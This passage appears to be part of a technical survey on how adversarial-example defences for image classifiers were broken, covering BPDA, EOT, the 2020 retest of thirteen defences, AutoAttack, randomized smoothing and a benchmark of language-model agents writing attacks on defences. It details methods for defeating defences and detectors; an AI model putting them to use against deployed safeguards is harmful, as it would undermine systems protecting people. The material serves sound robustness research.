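For x = 0.66 its entries are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up to a whole number recovers the real code. The study describes this as rounding down, which must be a mistake, since that would turn all ten entries into zeros. The first six entries rise at the same rate as x, so each has a derivative of 1, and the last four have a derivative of 0. The gradient for the pixel is therefore the sum of the network's derivatives with respect to the first six entries.

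This example also suggests why the real encoding has to stay in the forward pass. The network was trained on lists of zeros and ones, so its output for a list that starts with 0.56 and 0.46 is a poor guide to its output for the real encoding.

The encoding blocks some changes. With ten levels and a budget of 0.031, an attacker can't alter the code of a pixel at 0.66, because the pixel stays between 0.629 and 0.691. But a pixel at 0.68 can rise past 0.7, and one at 0.62 can fall below 0.6. If the pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, more than half of them would be close enough to a threshold to cross it. The attacker can therefore still make many changes, and each one flips a whole entry of the code.

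| Training of the encoded network | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with LS-PGA | 80% | 30% |

These figures are for ε = 0.031. With half that budget, BPDA still reduced the ordinary network to 1% accuracy. The adversarially trained network had some robustness, but its 30% accuracy is well below the 47% for PGD training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of LS-PGA, since a network trained against a weak attack doesn't learn to resist a stronger one. Networks trained on single-step attacks failed against PGD for a similar reason.

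### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each 299 by 299 pixel ImageNet photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331 before classifying it. An image of size r fits in (332 − r)² positions, so there are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The method needs no training, and with it an Inception v3 network still correctly classified 97.3% of the unaltered images that it had classified correctly without it.

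Random resizing combined with an adversarially trained network came second in the 2017 competition for which Tramèr and colleagues released their network, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Xie and colleagues report that the combination scored 0.924 out of 1 against 156 attacks, compared with 0.773 for ensemble adversarial training alone.

For their white-box tests, they considered attacking all 12,528 patterns at once but dismissed this as "computationally impossible". Instead, they attacked the classifier without randomness, then with one fixed pattern, then with a set of 21 fixed patterns. The table shows how often the randomised Inception v3 classified the resulting images correctly. DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

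| Attack | Computed without randomness | Computed on one pattern | Computed on 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, largest budget | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Athalye and colleagues quote 32.8% as the defence's claimed accuracy. That figure comes from a single-step attack, while the much stronger Carlini–Wagner attack left accuracy at 62.9%. When a stronger attack lowers accuracy less than a weaker one, it is a common sign of masked gradients.

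The iterative attacks worked on the patterns they were given. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 fixed patterns, but its examples stopped working when the defence drew new ones. In a smaller experiment, Xie and colleagues placed images of 330 by 330 pixels on a square of 331 by 331, which allows four positions. They attacked three of the positions and tested the fourth. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0.8% on the three, but accuracy on the fourth was 70.2%, although the images had moved by at most one pixel in each direction.

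Athalye and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and a linear example shows how it can arise. Suppose a classifier with 100 inputs receives each image through one of thousands of patterns. Each input's weight is the sum of two parts. One is +0.1 or −0.1 and is the same for all patterns, while the other is +0.2 or −0.2 and its sign varies randomly between patterns. The score is 0.5 under every pattern, and a negative score means a wrong label.

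An attacker now finds the smallest ℓ2 change that brings the score to zero on K known patterns. Much of that change exploits signs which other patterns don't share. On an unseen pattern, it lowers the score by only about

0.5 × K/(K + 4).

When the attack uses one known pattern, the score on an unseen pattern is still about 0.4 and the label almost never changes. With 21 known patterns, the score falls to about 0.08, but the classifier is still right on roughly three-quarters of unseen patterns. The attack barely succeeds on every pattern it used, which leaves no margin for any other.

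Averaging the gradient over many patterns cancels the parts that vary and leaves the signs that the patterns share. If the attacker uses these signs to perturb the input with the full ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the score falls by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model then mislabels the input under more than 99% of patterns, including those the attacker has never drawn.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) applies this to real networks. Let t be a transformation that the defence draws at random, and let E stand for the average over all the transformations it might draw. The attacker optimises the average output, using the rule

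∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))].

With a finite number of patterns, this holds because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and each pattern's probability is constant with respect to x. The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by drawing a few patterns, computing the gradient through each and taking the mean. Resizing and padding are differentiable once the random numbers are known, so the attacker doesn't need a substitute for them. The attacker draws new patterns at each step to keep the attack from settling on changes that suit one fixed set.

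The attack therefore never has to process all 12,528 patterns at once. At ε = 0.031, EOT reduced the accuracy of the randomised Inception v3 to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws. They don't give a figure for randomisation combined with an adversarially trained network, which was Xie and colleagues' best defence.

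### Transforming the image before classification

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways to remove an attacker's changes from an ImageNet photograph:

- **Cropping and rescaling** averages the predictions for 30 random crops.
- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds each colour value to one of eight levels.
- **JPEG compression** discards fine detail, as it does when a camera saves a photograph.
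- **Total variance minimisation** keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image consistent with them.
- **Quilting** rebuilds the image from patches of 5 by 5 pixels. It takes them from a collection of a million patches cut from unaltered photographs, and can choose at random among the ten closest matches.

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random. They expected simple filters to fail because an attacker can backpropagate through them, and they considered the last two methods the strongest. In their hardest tests, the attacker knew the network but not the transformation, which makes it weaker than the attacker in the ICLR study. However, they also claimed that the best transformations would be difficult to attack even for someone who knew them.

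Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, and BPDA with the identity function against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. They combined the two against total variance minimisation and quilting, averaging over random draws and treating each transformation as if it returned its input. In the original tests, the best defences kept over 60% accuracy at the smallest budget, a change with 1% of the image's ℓ2 length. The new attack reduced the strongest defence to 0% accuracy.

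Quilting fails even though every pixel in the rebuilt image comes from an unaltered photograph. The altered image determines which patches the algorithm selects, so an attacker can steer it towards patches that together produce the wrong label. Guo and colleagues told the researchers that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

### Stochastic activation pruning and a correction

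In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) put the randomness inside the network. They described attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the best strategy is generally random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always makes the same choice is easy to beat.

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly sets some of the values that a layer passes on to zero, and large values are more likely to survive. If the values are h₁, h₂ and so on, SAP draws from them r times with replacement, picking value j with probability

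pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|.

SAP sets any value it never draws to zero. After r draws, value j survives with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r, where pⱼ is its probability of being picked on each draw. SAP divides each surviving value by its qⱼ so that the average stays the same. With four draws from a layer with values 4, 3, 2 and 1, the survival probabilities are about 87%, 76%, 59% and 34%. When the smallest value survives, it becomes 2.9 instead of 1.

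Athalye and colleagues criticised the original paper for testing SAP with only a single gradient step. This was not quite fair, since Dhillon and colleagues had averaged gradients over random draws and run one iterative attack, although most of their tests used FGSM. Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP using EOT with ten draws per step. They also corrected a numerical fault, because dividing by survival probabilities near zero made the gradient explode. They reported that the attack reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031.

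These figures turned out to come from a weakened copy of SAP. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that the original defence averages the network's output over many random passes, a step Carlini left out when writing the copy. The researchers then doubled the number of draws, r, to reach the expected accuracy of about 83% on unaltered images. Doubling r prunes fewer values, which weakens the defence.

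When SAP used the original r and averaged its outputs over 100 passes, fewer than half of the published attack's targeted attempts succeeded at ε = 0.031, even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then computed adversarial examples on the same network without pruning, and the defended network assigned 70% of them to their target class. The attack that ignored the defence did better than the one designed for it, so the gradient was probably the problem.

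The researchers therefore attacked SAP with BPDA, which keeps the pruning in the forward pass but uses the ordinary network's gradient in the backward pass. This reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%. SAP is still one of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients, but the original evidence for its failure was wrong. The researchers found the mistake only because both teams had published their code.

Dhillon and Carlini also caution that BPDA does not always help. It deliberately uses an incorrect gradient, and it often weakens an attack unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

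### Searching where the gradient is usable

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model to replace each image with a similar, more typical one before classifying it. Finding that replacement takes a long calculation, and gradients tend to vanish or explode when computed through it. To get around this, Athalye and colleagues propose reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches over a different set of variables.

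Suppose g is the long calculation. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

The attacker then writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z. Since g doesn't alter these images, f(g(h(z))) equals f(h(z)), and the gradient passes only through h and the classifier f.

For example, suppose each input is a point in the plane, and g moves it to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1 by taking hundreds of tiny steps. The attacker can set h(z) = (cos z, sin z), which is on the circle for every angle z. The attacker then searches over one variable, z, and needs only the derivatives of sine and cosine, however many steps g takes.

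The method works only if g leaves those points unchanged. It defeats an idealised Defense-GAN, but the real one searches imperfectly and alters the attacker's images. The table's figures for both Defense-GAN and PixelDefend therefore come from BPDA.

### A detector beaten without being attacked

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried to recognise adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Their measure, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around a given input. On a flat surface, doubling the distance from a point takes in about four times as many neighbours, while in three-dimensional space it takes in about eight times as many. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

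LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k)].

Neighbour distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of about 1.7. Distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 8.5, because the neighbours are almost equally far away. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high LID because they lie just outside the region that normal images occupy and their neighbours tend to come from more than one part of that region. They measured LID at each layer of the network and trained a logistic regression model to separate adversarial images from normal and noisy ones. The model detected examples from five attacks well.

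They also tried an adaptive attack meant to fool the classifier while lowering the LID, but it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the nearest-neighbour search. The gradient shows how to move the image relative to its current neighbours, but the neighbours change as the image moves, so the direction soon becomes wrong.

The attackers targeted the classifier alone, ignoring the detector rather than repairing its gradient, and continued until the network was highly confident in the wrong label. At ε = 0.015, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. (The study's summary table lists 5% at the larger budget of 0.031, with no explanation for the difference.) The detector accepted 97% of these adversarial images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

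Ma and colleagues used the default settings of each attack and left the effect of confidence to future work. A possible explanation is that their examples stopped just past a decision boundary, where an image has neighbours on both sides, while a high-confidence example lies deep among images of the wrong class. Athalye and colleagues asked whether a high LID is a property of adversarial examples in general or a by-product of certain attacks. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, reached a similar view from separate experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They too found that LID had limits when they varied the confidence, and it was ineffective against adversarial examples computed on another network.

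### Are secrecy and cost a kind of protection?

A defender might object that these attacks assume too much, since real attackers can't predict which random numbers a defence will draw and have limited time and hardware. A defence that makes adversarial examples much harder to compute arguably offers protection even if the examples exist.

Athalye and colleagues reply that a defender may keep some things secret, including the random numbers, but that in a convincing threat model the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. They reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand steps. They argue that a model is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to compute instead of one.

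The results on randomness mostly support them. EOT did not need to know which random numbers the defence would draw, and its examples fooled Xie and colleagues' network on ten draws out of ten. Randomness can still help a defence, because an attacker who can't see the draw needs a change that works for most patterns. In the linear example above, a budget of 0.025 brings the score to zero under a known pattern, but bringing the average score over all patterns to zero takes about 0.05. An evaluator can measure this gain only with an attack that averages over the draws. Against random resizing, that attack reduced accuracy to zero at ε = 0.031, and the study gives no results for smaller budgets.

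The objection is stronger when attackers know less about the defence. In the 2017 competition, where attackers had no access to the defences, random resizing improved the score of an adversarially trained network. That protection may disappear once attackers know about the defence and adapt to it, so this result doesn't support a claim of white-box robustness.

In these cases, the amount of computation spent on an attack was a poor guide to a defence's robustness. The attack that Xie and colleagues called impossible needed only a small sample of patterns at each step. Against SAP, a simple change to the backward pass achieved more than running over 10,000 steps with the wrong gradient. SAP would have seemed robust if judged by how long it withstood the first attack.

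Cryptography relies on limits to computing power, and a good cipher multiplies an attacker's work by an astronomical factor while adding very little to its users' work. By contrast, averaging over ten random draws makes each attack step take about ten times as much computation, and SAP itself needs 100 passes through the network to classify each image.

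## Thirteen defences retested in 2020 and the checks now in use

The failures at ICLR 2018 changed how researchers tested new defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that hardly any defence papers tried an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They retested thirteen of the newer defences and found every one weaker than its inventors had claimed.

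### How the study chose its defences

All thirteen defences had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers wanted each defence to illustrate a different idea, so they kept only one of any two that seemed alike. They published their results for every defence they selected. The thirteen are therefore not a random sample, but the researchers didn't choose them based on whether the attacks had worked.

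Ten of the thirteen original papers included an adaptive attack, but it was often one that had broken an earlier defence and had not been changed to suit the new one. The retest needed no new techniques, and twelve of the thirteen teams that developed the defences confirmed its results. The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for six of the defences.

| Defence | Budget (ℓ∞) | Original evaluation | Retest |
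|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting output codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

The last three defences kept some robustness, but adversarial training can explain most of it. The network used in mixup inference kept 42.5% accuracy under attack without the defence. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. It did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives the same type of network over 40%.

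### k-winners-take-all

Most defences that mask gradients do so by accident, but Xiao and colleagues designed k-winners-take-all, published in 2020, to mask them deliberately. In an ordinary network, each unit usually passes on its value if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. With k-winners-take-all, a layer passes on only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose k is 2 and a layer computes the values 4, 3, 2.9 and 1. It passes on 4, 3, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.1, the layer passes on 4, 0, 3.1 and 0 instead, and the next layer receives a very different input. Many parts of a network can switch values in this way, so its loss jumps repeatedly as the image changes. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the output along a random direction and found plateaus separated by jumps, even though the plot covered changes to the input of at most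 0.1%. The gradient at any point describes only the plateau that point is on.

Xiao and colleagues ran PGD for 20 to 40 steps without restarts. Their black-box test used adversarial examples computed on a separately trained copy of the model. When PGD ran for 400 steps in the retest, the loss fluctuated so much that the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

The successful attack averaged the slope over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, it shifted the image in 20,000 random ways, with a standard deviation of 8/255, and combined the results into one direction. (The study's text describes comparing losses at different points, but its formula averages the gradients there.) Accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The defence had therefore made adversarial training ineffective, probably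 because the training attack did not produce strong adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding had weakened adversarial training for a similar reason.

### Error-correcting output codes

Verma and Swami (2019) borrowed an idea from telecommunications, where engineers add redundant digits to a message so the receiver can correct errors. They gave each class a codeword of zeros and ones and trained a separate network to predict each digit. The defence picks the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' outputs.

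Suppose the codeword for "cat" is 11100 and the codeword for "ship" is 00111. If the five networks output 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the squared distance is 0.71 to "cat" and 2.51 to "ship", so the defence classifies the image as "cat" even though the second network was wrong. An attacker has to fool several networks at once, and Verma and Swami hoped this would be hard because each network had learned a different task.

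They reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure can't be right, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier then has to give the same answer for all of them, so if the test set has ten equally common classes, the true robust accuracy is at most 10%. An attack that leaves 40% accuracy has missed adversarial examples for at least three-quarters of the images still classified correctly.

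Verma and Swami took the quick fall in accuracy as the perturbation budget grew as evidence that they had not masked the gradient. But accuracy can fall quickly and still be higher than it would be under a stronger attack.

Tramèr and colleagues found the likely cause in the code. Each network's output passed through a logistic function, then a logarithm, then the softmax, and the attack's loss took another logarithm. Some of these steps cancel in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each one, which can make the gradient zero, as happened in distilled networks.

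The attackers removed the logistic function and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with the logit-difference loss from the Carlini–Wagner attack. This reduced accuracy to below 20% at ε = 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, tried five random starts for each, and kept any adversarial example that appeared during the 100 steps instead of checking only the final step. These routine improvements reduced accuracy to below 5%.

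### Too few steps and the wrong objective

Some of the other evaluations failed although the defence left the gradient intact. For ensemble diversity, Pang and colleagues (2019) trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, so that a change which fools one would be less likely to fool the others. They tested it with ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the budget. The retest simply strengthened the attack:

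| Attack at ε = 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Followed by an attack along the decision boundary | 5% |
| The same, repeated several times | 0% |

The boundary attack works in the opposite direction to PGD. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Pang and colleagues had tried many attacks, but three of them were closely related to PGD, so if one failed, the others were likely to fail too.

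Mixup inference blends each image with randomly chosen images and averages the network's outputs. Its inventors attacked it by running PGD several times and averaging the resulting changes to the image. If every run fails, the average will probably fail too. The retest instead averaged the gradients at every step, as EOT does, and reduced accuracy to within 1.4 points of the undefended network's.

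Asymmetrical adversarial training was a harder case, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. It uses one adversarially trained detector per class. In the version shown in the first table, the model chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, raising both scores by 4 increases the attack's objective from 3 to 7, but the label doesn't change because the correct class now scores 9.

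Even an attack that could find the exact maximum of this objective might therefore fail. The attack used in the retest maximised the lead of one wrong class at a time over all the others, which reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%. The remaining accuracy appears to be real, because doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered it by only one more percentage point, and nothing in the design suggests masked gradients.

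Detectors failed for another reason. Roth and colleagues (2019) added random noise to each image and rejected the image if its logits changed in an unusual way. This caught many standard adversarial examples because PGD makes the network abnormally confident, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops so close to a decision boundary that noise easily changes the label. The retest altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When the attack also averaged over the noise, it always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the images, although the original paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

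Tramèr and colleagues advise other researchers not to use these attacks as templates. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

### Four warning signs

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed four results that suggest a defence masks its gradients. Every such defence they knew of showed at least one, but they warned that the list might not cover every case.

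An iterative attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack, because it can take the same first step and then look for something better. If it does less, it has probably got stuck at a poor local maximum. The comparison is uninformative when both attacks fail equally. On the rounded classifier in the second chapter, for example, FGSM and PGD both left the score almost unchanged because the gradient was zero.

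A white-box attacker has extra information and can also run any black-box attack, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is using that information badly. Transferred examples are the easiest way to make this comparison, but they work well only if the substitute model closely resembles the target. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can't normally disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less, such as the one for k-winners-take-all.

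If an attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified, that is a sign that the attack is flawed, because the attacker could replace each image with a picture of something else and accuracy should fall to zero. The defence based on error-correcting codes showed a version of this sign at ε = 0.5. So did another of the thirteen defences, a detector for speech recognition that compares the transcript of the start of a recording with the transcript of the whole. Its inventors' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise. The attack in the retest always succeeded, and the typical recording needed a change of 46 steps on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector. But an attack that reduces accuracy to zero at a huge budget may still miss many adversarial examples at a small one.

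The last sign is that random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. A working gradient should lead an attack to any examples common enough to find by chance. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. A random search that finds nothing is weak evidence of robustness. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, about one random pattern in 3.5 million flips the label, so 100,000 trials have only about a 3% chance of finding one.

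Random search also exposed a different fault in another of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier, which lost more than half its accuracy on MNIST after a few thousand random trials. The errors came from the classifier's own use of random numbers, not from the changes to the images. It misclassified even unaltered images in 5% to 10% of attempts, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

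### Attacks that don't use the gradient

An attacker who doesn't trust the gradient can estimate the slope from the model's outputs. The finite-difference method compares the loss on either side of the image:

slope along v ≈ [L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h,

where v is a direction and h is the distance moved.

The three-input classifier with rounding shows why h matters. The input was (0.4, 0.3, 0.7), and rounding to the nearest tenth made every derivative zero. If the attacker moves the first value by h = 0.01, rounding cancels the change and the estimate is also zero. With h = 0.1, the loss is 0.252 when the first value is 0.5 and 0.420 when it is 0.3, so the estimated slope is −0.84. This matches the gradient of the classifier without rounding. Averaging the defended classifier's gradients would not help, because they are zero on every plateau.

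Estimating the slope for each value separately takes 6,144 evaluations for one step on a 32 by 32 colour image. Attackers can use fewer evaluations by estimating the slope along random directions that change many values at once. These estimates are noisier, and randomness in the defence adds more noise.

The Square attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, doesn't estimate a slope at all. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

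1. Add vertical stripes to the image, with every value changed by +ε or −ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, change all the values in the square to ε above or ε below their originals.
3. Keep the new square if the correct class's lead over its strongest rival shrinks. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

The attack can succeed where one random trial would fail because it builds on partial successes. On the rounded 100-input classifier, a change of 0.1 survives the rounding, so a trial that moves more inputs in the harmful direction lowers the score. The search keeps that improvement and then tries another change.

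The search needs outputs detailed enough to show small improvements. It also works poorly when the output varies at random, as it did in Boytsov and colleagues' random ensembles. Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label, but usually take many queries. According to Tramèr and colleagues, these attacks can match gradient attacks if they run until they stop improving. A failed search with a few thousand queries therefore doesn't establish that the model is robust.

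### AutoAttack

The results of an attack depend on its settings, as the test of ensemble diversity showed. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 so that evaluators would not need to choose them. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if it survives all of them:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- **APGD with the DLR loss** does the same with a loss that doesn't depend on the overall size of the logits. The current standard version targets several wrong classes in turn.
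- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, by repeatedly approximating the decision boundary with a flat surface and moving towards it.
- **The Square attack** provides a test that doesn't use the gradient.

APGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and can halve them as it runs, so it explores widely at first and searches more finely later. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, then more often. At each check, it halves the step size if the loss rose in fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last one. From the second check on, it also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the previous check and the step size has stayed the same. After halving, it returns to the best point so far. Each step also carries over part of the previous movement, which helps the attack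 keep going in a useful direction.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported. A standard test makes defences easier to compare, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack.

However, AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks and can't adapt to each defence. Croce and Hein tested it on four of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study, and Tramèr and colleagues report that it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely. It also can't test many detectors directly, because its attacks are designed to change the label, not to avoid rejection. The version for randomised models averages gradients but leaves out FAB and the Square attack, so an evaluator has to run those separately.

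### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, the evaluator doesn't know whether an adversarial example existed. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a test in which the evaluator changes the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the attack finds it. The test works like a unit test in software engineering, which runs a piece of code on a problem with a known answer.

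For each test image, the evaluator replaces the network's last layer with a new two-class classifier. The evaluator trains it with one label for points sampled near the image and the other label for one or more points at the edge of the budget. Once the classifier separates the two groups, each point in the second group is an adversarial example by construction. The evaluator then runs the original attack from the original image without using the locations of those points.

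A sound attack should find the planted example for nearly every image. The evaluator also runs a random search, because the test is too easy if random guesses find the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences. Eleven of the evaluations failed, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed.

An attack that fails the test is too weak, but one that passes may still be too weak. The planted examples may be easier to find than the real ones, and replacing the last layer could remove the fault that hides the real ones. In a distilled network, for example, the gradient vanishes because the logits are huge. A new last layer may produce logits small enough to give a usable gradient.

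### Checks reported for a recent defence

Many authors now report such checks, but readers still have to examine them. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) placed randomly chosen small filters in front of a fixed ImageNet classifier. They trained the filters so that the gradients through different filters would point in different directions, which should make averaging less useful to an attacker. The design resembles the front ends that Boytsov and colleagues found to mask gradients. The table shows the reported accuracy for a ResNet-v2 classifier with a budget of 4/255.

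| Attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the filters | 76.19% | 74.30% |
| Averages over the filters (EOT) | 53.78% | 50.12% |
| EOT and BPDA | 60.19% | 58.73% |

The adaptive attacks did more damage than the attacks that ignored the defence, which is a good sign for the evaluation. Guesmi and Shafique cite 60.19% and 58.73% in their main discussion, but their table contains lower figures. Each figure is an upper bound, so the relevant one is the lowest, 50.12%. Adding BPDA made the attack weaker, probably because the filters are differentiable and BPDA replaced their correct derivatives with approximate ones.

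They also compared the computed gradient of a vision transformer with finite differences along random directions. The typical mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they took as evidence that the gradients were informative. But such a network usually takes images with 150,528 values, and the typical gradient had a length of 1.67, so the slope along a random direction is only about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. The mismatch was at least as large as the slope, and a computed gradient of zero would have given a mismatch about as small. Comparing them along the gradient's own direction would be more informative, because the predicted slope there is 1.67.

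### A guarantee from random noise

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to the input within a certain distance alters the classifier's answer. It doesn't involve an attack, so it avoids the problem of weak attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works with any classifier, including one whose gradient is useless.

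The method starts with an ordinary classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier from it. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, asks f for a label, and repeats this many times. Its answer is the most common label. If f gives that label with probability p, and p is above one half, the smoothed answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

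R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a normally distributed value has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the case of a flat decision boundary at a distance d from the image. Noise changes the label only if it moves the image more than d towards the boundary, so f gives the original label with probability p = Φ(d/σ). Rearranging gives d = σΦ⁻¹(p). If an attacker moves the image straight to the boundary, the noise pushes it to either side equally often, and moving it any further across changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any classifier with the same p, whatever the shape of its boundary, the original label cannot lose its majority at a shorter distance.

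The evaluator can't know p exactly in practice, so they classify many noisy copies of the image and calculate a lower limit for p that holds with high confidence, such as 99.9%. This restricts the radius even if every copy gets the same label. With σ = 0.5, 1,000 copies with the same label certify a radius of at most about 1.23, and 100,000 certify about 1.91. Certifying each image therefore takes thousands of passes through the network.

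Noise with a larger σ can give a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. Researchers train the network on noisy images because p will usually be low otherwise, but this training makes the network somewhat less accurate on images without noise.

The certificate covers only the stated measure of distance. On a 32 by 32 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers a change to every value only if each changes by less than three brightness levels, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows eight. On a 224 by 224 image, the same radius covers less than half a level per value. The certificate does not cover rotating the object or changing the lighting. It also guarantees only that the classifier's answer will stay the same, not that it is correct, so certified accuracy counts only images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is large enough.

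Guesmi and Shafique list certified accuracies for a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet: 56% at a radius of 0.5, 45% at 1.0 and 20% at 3.0. Their own defence, DRIFT, kept 65.13%, 55.34% and 27.45% under attack at the same distances. They note that the two kinds of figure are not equivalent. At 0.5, the smoothed network's true robust accuracy is at least 56%, apart from a small chance of sampling error, while DRIFT's is at most 65.13%. An uncertified image might also be safe, because the proof assumes the worst classifier consistent with the measured p.

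### Language models that write attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could thoroughly test every defence, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. Language-model agents might change this, since they can read a defence's code, then write, run and revise an attack on it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to measure how well agents do this.

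An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), explains how they collected the defences. They searched 612,495 research papers and narrowed them down to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. Most of the code no longer ran, often because it depended on outdated software. They managed to run the defences from 46 papers, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 more from a Google self-study course, for which published defences had been rewritten to be easy to analyse.

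An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed budget. It breaks the defence if accuracy on those images is less than half the accuracy on the originals. The benchmark can check this automatically, however the agent produced the images. The later version gives these success rates:

| Attacker | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
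| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

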